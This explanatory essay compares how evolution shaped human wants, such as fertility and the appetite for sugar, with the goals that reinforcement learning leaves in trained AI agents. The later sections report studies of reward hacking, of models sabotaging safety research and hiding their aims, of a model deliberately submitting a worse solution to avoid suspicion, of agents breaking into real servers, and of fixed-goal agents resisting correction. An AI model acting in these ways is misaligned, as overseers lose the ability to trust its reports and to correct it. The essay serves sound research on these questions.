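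Sugar is a standard example. Foragers found sweetness mainly in ripe fruit and honey, so a strong liking for it led them to useful calories. Plantations later made sugar cheap, and in Britain consumption per person more than quadrupled during the eighteenth century. Too much sugar contributes to tooth decay, obesity and diabetes. But most people who die of diabetes have already finished having children, so a sweet tooth probably harms people's health more than it reduces the number of descendants they have.

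Through most of evolutionary history, animals that wanted sex had young whether or not they wanted them. Contraception breaks that link, and the United Nations counted nearly a billion women using some form of it in 2021. Jacob Cannell (2023) notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that people were already making forerunners of the condom at least 5,000 years ago. French couples began having smaller families in the eighteenth century, mostly through withdrawal. New technology made births easier to avoid, but people already had reasons to want fewer of them.

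### Falling birth rates

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate. Our World in Data (2026) defines this as the average number of children women would have if they lived through their reproductive years and had babies at the current rate for each age. The world figure was over five in the 1960s, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 now.

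The world's fertility rate may already have fallen below replacement, the rate that keeps a population stable in the long run. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think it probably has. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate a rate of at most 2.19 births per woman for 2026. They put replacement at 2.20, a little above the usual 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. The difference between 2.19 and 2.20 is well within the margin of error. Many countries don't record every birth, and *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current global estimates that range from 2.2 to 2.29.

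The decline in fertility rates is much clearer than their exact levels. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* reports that a woman in Mexico could expect to have about seven children in 1970. By 2025 the figure was 1.51. Colombia's rate that year was 1.01 and Thailand's was 0.87. At Thailand's rate, each generation is about 40 per cent as large as the one before. World population is still growing because the large generations born decades ago are now having children and older people are living longer.

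Nobody has a full explanation for the recent fall in birth rates. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found that it has been concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women, so wealth alone can't account for it. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it. The effect of expensive housing is unclear, because it makes owners richer and renters poorer. This leaves changes in preferences and social norms, an explanation they accept "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that modern life, with its long education and demanding careers, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that birth control also contributed, but with delays, because it has often been harder to get than simple accounts imply.

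Small changes in behaviour can have large effects on the average number of children per woman because children come in whole numbers. Suppose that among ten women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and two have three, which averages 1.8. If one woman with two children and one with three had none instead, the average would drop to 1.3, even though the other eight women had made the same choices.

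### Selection in modern populations

Genes can't have caused a fall this fast, but selection continues in modern populations. Researchers study it with polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) examined the reproductive histories of 109,120 Icelanders. People whose variants predicted more education had fewer children and had them later. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and the researchers think the whole could be falling two or three times as fast.

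In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022), Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui tested 33 polygenic scores, which predict traits from DNA, in about 350,000 British people old enough to have finished having children. Twenty-three scores were clearly associated with family size, and those that predicted higher earnings, more education or better health generally predicted fewer children. The averages of several scores shifted by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Somebody with an average score in the oldest group would rank at about the 48th or 52nd percentile in the youngest, depending on the direction of the shift. Emigration, or differences in who volunteered for the study, could explain some of that shift.

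Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern with economics. A higher wage makes children more affordable, but it also means losing more income for time spent away from work. The lost income seems to matter more among people on low incomes, where the associations were strongest. Among richer people the two effects roughly cancel out. On this account, selection depends on how a society arranges work and childcare, and could change direction if those arrangements did. Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, warns that hidden differences between groups in a sample can produce misleading results, and that few studies cover non-white populations.

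Selection can change people a great deal if it has long enough. About 9,000 years ago, before people kept dairy animals, European adults could not digest the sugar in milk. *Spotting Signs of Natural Selection* (2004) describes how herders who could digest it left more children, so that most people with herding ancestors now have the genetic variant that makes this possible. Smaller changes can take less time. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review, cites a Canadian population with stable customs and high fertility, in which women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years in response to selection. Selection also favoured early births in twentieth-century Estonia. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that, among women with only primary education, those who had their first child one standard deviation later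 had fewer children, by about 30 per cent of the average number. Estonian women still came to have their first children later, because culture changed faster than genes.

Some participants in the discussion of Cannell's essay expect selection to reverse the fall in births, since people who want many children will pass on whatever genes make them want them. The Price equation gives a rough idea of the time this would take. If types breed true, the average number of children rises each generation by the genetic variance in family size divided by the average family size. Suppose the average is 1.5 children, the standard deviation is 1.3, and genes account for a tenth of the variance:

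$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{0.1 \times 1.3^2}{1.5} \approx 0.11 \text{ children per generation}$$

The average would get back to 2.1 after a little over six generations, or nearly 200 years. This assumes that the same genes keep favouring large families, which is doubtful because the reasons for having children have changed so much in the last 50 years.

### What counts as success

Whether evolution failed with humans depends on whether success means that people want fitness for its own sake, that their wants lead them to reproduce, or that the species has multiplied. People may not want fitness for its own sake yet still want things that lead them to reproduce, and the species may have multiplied enormously even if its members' wants no longer have that effect. Birth rates show that human wants now lead to much less reproduction than people could manage. Soares and Cannell argue mostly about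 the first and third criteria.

Soares argues that almost nobody wants fitness for its own sake. He imagines an offer to kill you and turn your atoms into something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would refuse in horror, but this doesn't quite settle the question, because fear of death is also an evolved drive and could outweigh a real wish for more copies of one's genes. In another example, which avoids this problem, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a device that calculates how to get the same genetic benefits more effectively and makes up for any loss of attractiveness to mates. A person who wanted fitness would accept. Soares also points out that parents would still love their children if the children somehow swapped their DNA for silicon, even though the children would no longer carry the parents' genes.

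Cannell replies that some people do seem to pursue something like fitness. Old noble families cared intensely about their bloodlines, and a few men have committed crimes to father more children through sperm donation. TekhneMakre, his opponent in the 2023 dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, accepts a few such cases but considers them very rare. Cannell says it doesn't matter if most individuals fail to maximise their offspring, because in many species only a small fraction reproduce at all. TekhneMakre answers that individuals should be judged against what they could have done. A stag that loses every fight tried to breed and failed, whereas many childless people could easily have had children and chose not to.

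Cannell's main argument is that humans have thrived as a species. If a gap between what evolution selects for and the brain's goals usually led to disaster, he would expect a species to die out soon after becoming intelligent. Instead, he writes, humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. That figure is about right, since there are some 8 billion people and probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees.

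Critics object that selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to total numbers. In the Hawk–Dove game, for example, hawks spread while making the population worse off. Cannell says his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, because humans have not failed by any reasonable one. That is fair, but large numbers are weak evidence of what an animal wants. One commenter on his essay measures success by total body mass, which puts cattle ahead of humans. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food, so we can't infer from their success how well their own goals match fitness.

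The human population grew mostly because people wanted their children to live. Around 1800, some four in ten children died before the age of five, and now about one in 25 does. Parents' efforts to keep their children alive raised the population even as they had fewer children. TekhneMakre argues more generally that people build technology for their own purposes, and that the additional copies of their DNA are a temporary side effect. If so, population size is a poor guide to what people will do with still more power.

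Cannell also points out that nobody has found the ruins of earlier civilisations, such as those of intelligent dinosaurs that stopped breeding. The lack of ruins is weak evidence that intelligent species usually survive, because there may never have been any intelligent species before humans. He accepts that humans could not have observed their own extinction, which makes their survival weaker evidence too.

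Cannell's comparison with AI assumes there are many separate AIs. A population can pursue a goal that each member holds only weakly, because the members' other aims differ and mostly cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 agents puts one unit of effort into a shared goal and ten units into a randomly chosen aim of its own. The shared effort adds up to 10,000 units, while the random efforts leave a net of only about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. But if the agents are copies of one AI model, they may all have the same other aim, which would then get ten times as much effort as the shared goal. Cannell thinks the comparison would fail if a single AI took over the world. He likens this to giving one medieval person magical power over everyone, and puts the chance that the resulting world would still do well by genetic fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, which he considers uncomfortably low.

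Steven Byrnes separates several claims that people in this dispute tend to mix up. He argues that evolution shows a learner may not want what its training scores it on, but doesn't show that a learner cannot want it. Among billions of people, somebody almost certainly knows what inclusive fitness is and tries to maximise it. Byrnes won't say how often training fails catastrophically without details of the learning algorithm, and he doesn't think evolution is similar enough to AI training to help much.

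He also doubts that an AI that wants something close to its training score will always end up producing a high score. Pursuing that goal could stop producing a high score once the AI can invent new technology and reshape the world. For example, people might one day upload their minds to computers. That would be a complete failure if evolution's score counts only DNA in living cells, but it could be a huge success if the score also counts the same information in a computer. Both scores fit everything that has happened so far equally well, so we can't tell from human history which one evolution was "really" using.

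### Which wants stayed robust

A want can be robust in the sense that people keep pursuing much the same thing, or in the sense that it still helps them reproduce. Care for children is robust in the first sense. In many Western countries, both mothers and fathers spend more time on childcare than they did in the 1960s, although they have fewer children. People have also used new technology to have children as well as to avoid pregnancy, and more than 10 million babies have been born through IVF since 1978. But caring about a child is different from wanting as many children as possible, and parents who want to do a lot for each child have a reason to stop at one or two.

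The desire for status has also survived, but its effect on reproduction has changed. In many non-industrial societies, men with higher status have tended to have more surviving children. In modern Britain, genetic variants associated with higher earnings are also associated with having fewer children. People still want others' respect, but getting it often requires years of education and work at the ages when having children is easiest.

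Friendship, too, is still easy to recognise after thousands of years. People keep friends they met in childhood, now even across oceans. The effect of friendship on fitness is harder to judge, since a friend may help with a sick child or give someone reasons to go out instead of starting a family.

The effects of the appetites for sugar and sex have changed more than those of parental love, probably because a sensation can satisfy these appetites, at least for a while. Sucralose tastes sweet without providing calories, and sex feels good whether or not it can lead to pregnancy. A parent's love is harder to satisfy with a substitute because it is directed at a particular child. Parents who learned that their daughter was ill would not be content with a drug that made them feel she was well. They use whatever they know about the world to find out how she is, so their care usually becomes more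 effective as they learn more.

This difference has exceptions. Lonely people can become attached to a chatbot that imitates a friend, and many people treat a dog rather like a child. Sexual desire often includes love for a particular person. Still, a want directed at something in the world seems more likely to survive new technology than one that a feeling can satisfy. Even a want that survives doesn't necessarily serve fitness, since parents love a child whether or not the child will ever have children.

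### How much one case can prove

People care about their children, not just about the pleasant feelings children give them, and this may also be evidence about reinforcement learning (RL). Human brains learn partly from reward, yet people care about many things besides reward, which might suggest that RL agents in general tend to care about the world. In an online exchange between two researchers, one replied that this inference is very weak, because evolution could have added other mechanisms to make people care about real children and real food.

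The strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the human case would be if RL agents usually did care about reward. Suppose that humans would still have had an 80 per cent chance of caring about the world. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds that agents usually care about other things by

$$\frac{P(\text{humans care about the world} \mid \text{agents usually care about other things})}{P(\text{humans care about the world} \mid \text{agents usually care about reward})} \le \frac{1}{0.8} = 1.25$$

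The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the whole fraction can't exceed 1.25. If the top were 0.9, the odds would shift by a factor of only 1.125. The table shows how the limit changes with the assumed probability, and what happens to someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Chance that humans would care about the world even if RL agents usually care about reward | Largest possible shift in the odds | A 50% belief rises to at most |
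|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 51% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 | 83% |
| 5% | 20 | 95% |

The other researcher preferred an estimate of about 20 per cent, which could shift by up to 5. He argued that an ancestor who cared only about the good feeling of seeing a son thrive would have looked after the son anyway, so there was little selection pressure for anything else. When his opponent asked whether such a person would die to save the child, he thought probably not, though he could imagine ways learned habits might lead to the same sacrifice, and he lowered his confidence somewhat. Their disagreement about the human case is therefore mostly about how much evolution added to ordinary reward learning.

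The number of people alive adds little evidence. If evolution did add a mechanism that makes people care about their children, nearly everyone has inherited it, so 8 billion people are closer to one observation than to 8 billion. By contrast, five independent cases that each multiplied the odds by 1.25 would together multiply them by about 3.

The same reasoning limits how much anyone can infer about AI from the gap between human wants and fitness. Human ancestors had no concept of fitness, so humans would probably have ended up wanting other things even if training usually made learners want their score whenever they could understand it. If the chance of humans wanting other things in that case was 90 per cent, the human example can raise the odds that training usually instils some other goal by a factor of at most 1.11. Estimating how often learners come to want something other than their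 score requires many cases with different learners and rewards, which AI researchers can produce by training agents and testing them in new situations.

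## What reinforcement learning leaves trained agents pursuing

When researchers put trained agents in new situations, some pursue something that was only correlated with reward in training. Others, mostly large language models, behave as if their goal were to get a high score.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that people who describe RL agents as reward maximisers misread what training does. In REINFORCE, a simple RL method, each update has the form

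$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where α is the step size and R is the return that followed action a in situation s. R appears only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation inside the network led to the action, and the network usually never observes it. That computation might concern dust or chess positions and have nothing to do with reward.

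Training also can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes. Suppose a cleaning robot could earn an enormous reward by rewriting its reward counter, but would try this only once in a billion episodes. A training run of a million episodes then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including an attempt, so the size of the reward makes almost no difference to what the robot learns.

Offline RL, in which an agent learns only from recordings of behaviour, is an extreme case. In 2023 Anqi Li and colleagues found that on many standard datasets such agents still performed well when trained with rewards that were all zero or had the wrong sign. Offline methods keep an agent close to the recorded behaviour, so most of what it learned came from the recordings. Agents that learn from their own attempts are much more sensitive to the reward.

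Critics of Turner's essay accept the formula but doubt that it settles what a capable agent will aim at. An agent can get more reward without doing the intended task better, even if it doesn't tamper with anything. If a person or a model grades its answers, it can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the grader will like. Suppose that aiming at correct answers earns 0.90 on average and aiming at the grader's approval earns 0.92. Under the replicator equation, the second motive needs about 230 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour to half, compared with 4.6 units if it earned a full point more. This growth is slow, but training runs are long. The usual reply is that a small advantage in reward needn't be decisive, because other features of training, such as a bias towards simpler networks, may favour the motive that earns less.

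An agent that understood its own training might also try to influence the result, but whether it should seek or avoid reward depends on what reward strengthens. Suppose an agent likes raspberries and knows that training will reward it for picking blueberries. If reward strengthens the particular urge behind each action, the agent should avoid blueberries to protect its tastes, much as people avoid addictive drugs. If reward strengthens the whole policy, including a plan to pick blueberries now and stay fond of raspberries, the agent should pick blueberries eagerly, and its behavior would look just like that of an agent that loves blueberries.

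These objections don't refute the modest version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't necessarily aim at reward. A stronger claim, that agents won't aim at reward, depends on what the agent can understand and on how often aiming at reward leads to more reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through automatically generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin.

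In the original training levels, agents earned the same reward whether they ran right or went to the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the levels, agents missed it much less often, because those levels rewarded the two behaviors differently. Adding more levels of the original kind, however many, would not have created that difference.

Some critics of the argument from evolution see this result as consistent with training, not as a failure, since anyone who knew which behaviours training had strengthened could have predicted it. That is true, but it helps developers only if they notice that "go to the coin" and "run right" both fit the training levels. This is easy to notice with a coin and a corridor, but very many descriptions could fit the training of an agent that has worked on thousands of programming tasks.

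### Predicting goals from a training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what agents would pursue from how they had trained. Their agents viewed small mazes from above and learned to find an object in them. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step subtracted 0.1. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, in red, blue or black, which made 12 possible goals. Twelve agents each trained on one goal for three million steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another three million steps on a second goal, which was always red or black, producing 96 more agents.

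In the tests, each maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added the color green and two new shapes, which made 276 possible pairs of objects, and ran every agent through 100 mazes for each pair. The agents had only seen one object at a time before, so training had not determined how they would choose between two, and they could easily have behaved erratically.

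The agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs of objects to give each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This figure also covers 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

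An agent trained on red crosses mostly went after crosses of any colour, while one trained on red diamonds mostly went after red things. Both had earned reward in the same way, but crosses stood out to this kind of network and diamonds did not. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence. A developer who knew only the reward could not have predicted whether the agent trained on red diamonds would come to value the colour or the shape.

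Earlier goals also affected what agents pursued later. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went after blue things and diamonds, although neither had been rewarded for three million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed little preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on red crosses alone.

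Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal as a whole is worth some target amount v*. If all features are equally noticeable, the change in each stage is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here w lists the values of the features, and φ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature. The numerator is the amount by which the goal's value still falls short of v*. Each goal has two features, so each gets half of this shortfall. With v* set to 1 and all feature values starting at 0, the model gives these results.

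| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the agent already likes red when it first meets a red cross, so it goes to the cross and gets the reward. Only half of the target value is missing, and half of that goes to red. The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although the last stage rewarded only crosses.

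Psychologists found the same effect in animals in the 1960s and called it blocking. Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, and then presented a light together with the noise. The rats learned little about the light, because they already expected a shock after the noise. In the standard model of learning within a lifetime, a prediction error of zero likewise produces no change.

The full version of Brown and Young's model allows some features to be more noticeable than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents. Its average error was 0.151, where 0 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, and one that used both goals but ignored their order had an error of 0.153. Order therefore explains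 little of the overall pattern, though it matters a great deal in some cases. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

Developers also train language models in stages. If these models followed the same pattern, one that had learned to please people might learn little about correctness from a later stage in which pleasing people already earned most of the reward. Nobody has shown this. The maze agents were small networks that all shared one design, each training history was run only once, and the agents' goals came from a preset list of colours and shapes.

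### Simpler policies that score worse

In CoinRun, running right and going to the coin earned the same reward in training. Training can also settle for a while on a policy that earns less reward than another it could have learned. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens when the policy that earns less is simpler.

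In one experiment, a simulated mouse searched for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The mouse received more reward for reaching the cheese in fewer steps. Its behaviour usually went through three stages, with long plateaus and fairly abrupt changes between them. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner and passed through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. In the third stage, it went straight to the cheese.

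The second policy finds the cheese in about 58 per cent of episodes. It succeeds in the 40 per cent where the cheese is in the corner, and in the three in ten of the others where the cheese happens to lie up and to the left. If training stopped at this point, the mouse would seek out corners, even though the cheese was somewhere else in most episodes. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse never learned a better policy.

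Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with a theory of an idealised learner that spreads its confidence over all possible settings of a network's weights. After n episodes, this learner favours whichever region of settings has the lowest value of

$$F = nG + \lambda \ln n$$

G is the regret, the amount by which a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. The complexity λ is low if many nearby settings of the weights produce nearly the same regret, so that the policy takes up a lot of room. The first term grows faster than the second, so simplicity matters most early on and performance matters most in the end. The learner switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one when

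$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}$$

where Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG the difference in regret. Over 25 training runs, the researchers estimated average complexities of 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages, so complexity rose as regret fell. The last two differ by about 203. If their regrets differed by 0.1, the switch would come after about 20,000 episodes. If they differed by only 0.01, it would take about 250,000. A simple policy that is nearly as good as the intended one can therefore last a very long time.

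The theorem applies to the idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relation to gradient descent is an open problem. The experiment supports the predicted order of events but doesn't test the formula's numerical predictions. The theory does give some support to the objection to Turner's critics that a simpler motive could persist even if working out what the grader wants always earns slightly more reward.

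Training can also produce the wrong motive because it is simpler to learn than the right one. A reward model trained on people's choices may learn that longer answers are better, because length is easier to represent than quality. Elliott and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in many different environments might learn to gather resources everywhere, because that is simpler than learning a separate policy for each environment. The agent would then have a drive that was not the most rewarded behaviour in any single environment, though this is speculation.

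### How cheating spreads

In large language models, researchers have mostly studied what happens after training rewards cheating. In an early experiment from 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned small tricks would go on to larger ones. They trained it on tasks that rewarded first flattery and then editing a checklist, and finally gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code in 45 of about 33,000 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000.

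Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a much stronger effect in November 2025. They took a pretrained model, trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, and then used RL on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program with a signal of success before any test could run. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its scores on every test of other misconduct got worse. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers included private reasoning about hiding its real aims, though no reward had ever depended on this or on the sabotage.

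Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not in longer tasks with tools. Three other remedies worked better. The first two were to stop the model from learning to cheat, for instance by penalising cheating, and to make the safety training more varied. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

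The third remedy is the most informative because it changed only the meaning of the cheating, while the reward and the cheating itself stayed the same. This fits persona selection, the view that a model that cheats against instructions becomes more like a character who would do other bad things. It also supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever produced an action, since the same cheating can come from obedience or bad faith. But Khursheed, Morris and Roger, whose experiments are described below, report that other researchers found in 2026 that documents describing cheating as acceptable did not prevent the wider misconduct once a model had learned to cheat.

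In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a good character could withstand rewards for bad behaviour. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released publicly, to follow a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it with RL that rewarded breaking those rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded models for answering them. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 per cent of new requests of this kind, up from 8 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the models with character training. After 120 steps, the models differed little. The rate still reached 65 per cent when the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts.

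In 92 per cent of the trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The figure was only 34 per cent for the original model, which often gave no justification. Khursheed and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which a Claude model justified continuing to attack real computer systems by reasoning that they were simulated. RL can apparently leave a rule in place but train the model to argue that it does not apply, as people also do when a rule gets in the way of something they want.

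In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on programming tasks with loopholes, then tested them on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of these problems. The models with character training also learned to cheat, and on another set, automated monitors caught fewer of their cheats.

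But the models showed little of the wider misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen. After the training on loopholes, they took harmful actions slightly more often in one test, but still almost never showed extreme signs, such as a wish to harm people. On written tasks unlike the programming ones, the models with character training still cheated about half as often as the original model. The two studies used different models and tasks, and gpt-oss-20b had already gone through OpenAI's own post-training, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

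### Models that reason about their graders

A model that cheats on tests may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards, which would carry over to any task with a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking. It counts a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that the model represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. This definition is compatible with Turner's point, because a model can earn high reward without any such beliefs.

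Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it looks the same as doing what the developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what two copies of a model believed by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. These preferences were reversed in the other copy's documents. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how such code runs, so a difference between the copies would show whose wishes the model followed.

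The researchers had to change both parties' preferences together because, in early tests that changed only one, models inferred that everyone else shared it. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please either the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the paired method correctly identified which of the two each model favored. It was less reliable for a model trained to please users, perhaps because that training had not fully worked.

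The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

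In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. In one example, the late version's reasoning included both leadership's view that a broken promise was a serious failure and the point that its answers were usually graded on passing tests. It broke the promise anyway. A similar pattern appeared in a test where models had an incentive to falsify reports.

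Training on cheating made a larger version of gpt-oss more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, which shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average before the training and by 86 points after it. These results are good evidence that RL can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. They are weaker evidence about the models people use, which also go through safety training. The method can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal.

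Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated during training about what a grader would check. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models can also be aware of a grader without writing about it. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads a network's internal activity detected signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the task nor the model had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it got less reward, which shows that it was using what it knew about the grader to get its score.

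The clearest case outside an experiment is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test would score them.

### How this compares with the human case

The agents that ran right or went for red things are the closest match to humans. Like human ancestors, they had no concept of their training score and came to pursue whatever was easy to detect and had coincided with success. When their surroundings changed, they kept the old aim and stopped earning the reward, much as people who use contraception still desire sex. Yudkowsky and Soares's squirrel example describes this kind of learner well.

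The late version of o3 fits the comparison with evolution less well. It had learned that its answers were graded and could infer what the grader was likely to reward. Hardly any humans pursue fitness in a comparable way, even though many now understand it. One reason may be that people learned about fitness only after selection had given them their drives, whereas a language model is trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins. The closest human parallel is learning within a lifetime, as when a student notices what examiners reward and studies only that.

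Some trained models pursue something very close to their training score. This counts against a simple reading of the argument from evolution, according to which a trained AI will end up wanting something other than its score. It shouldn't reassure developers much, though, because the score is only their attempt to describe what they want.

Trained agents also often do what their developers intended. When the coin was put in varied places, agents usually went to it, and the mouse eventually went to the cheese. A language model's good behaviour is harder to explain. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and an observer who saw only those trials would have called it honest.

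The remedy depends on what the agent has learned. If it has learned to run right, developers can move the coin in some of the training levels so that running right earns less than going to the coin. If it has learned to work out what the grader wants, a new level with a correct grader gives it no reason to change, because it will work out the right answer there too. Developers would have to find cases where the grader is wrong and correct the grader before training on them, or test the agent where it believes nobody is grading.

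## One fixed goal or many competing ones

A model that works out what each new grader wants may have one overriding goal, to score well, or it may have many wants and habits, of which guessing what graders want is only one. The difference matters for safety. All of a fixed-goal agent's behaviour serves a single goal that nothing inside it can change, so nobody could argue it out of a bad goal, and it would have reason to stop people from correcting it. An agent that has many goals and revises them as it learns might be open to persuasion, as people sometimes are.

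Some AI safety researchers expect training to produce fixed-goal agents. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Training scores everything a network does by one rule.
2. It strengthens whatever in the network raises that score.
3. A capable network therefore ends up with one goal that governs all its behaviour.
4. The agent then protects this goal, because it would achieve less of what it now wants if it came to want something else.

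Step 4 explains only why an agent would keep a fixed goal once it had one. The usual illustration is Gandhi, who would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people because he didn't want anyone killed. Step 3 has to explain where the fixed goal comes from, but it rests on the assumption that a learner trained on one fixed score will have one fixed goal. An education ministry might judge schools by exam results alone, yet teachers at the best schools could care about chemistry, their pupils, or getting home on time. Similarly, a single reward can strengthen many separate habits, each in the tasks where it helped.

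The opposite inference, that humans have many revisable goals because they evolved in an open world, has a similar gap. People evolved separate reward circuits for food, pain, sex and company, so they might have had many wants even if their surroundings had never changed. A network's goals can also change after its weights are frozen, since the same network can portray a cautious doctor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in the next.

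### The human counterexample

In 2022 a critic of step 3 asked why anyone assumes that advanced AI will have a goal that nothing inside it can update. Humans, the only known example of human-level intelligence, don't have such a goal. An eight-year-old who loves spaceships may grow up to study engineering and later switch to theoretical physics. The child would not have understood the adult's interests, and the adult doesn't regret the change. An agent with a fixed goal could realize that its original idea of a spaceship was childish, but it would keep serving that idea.

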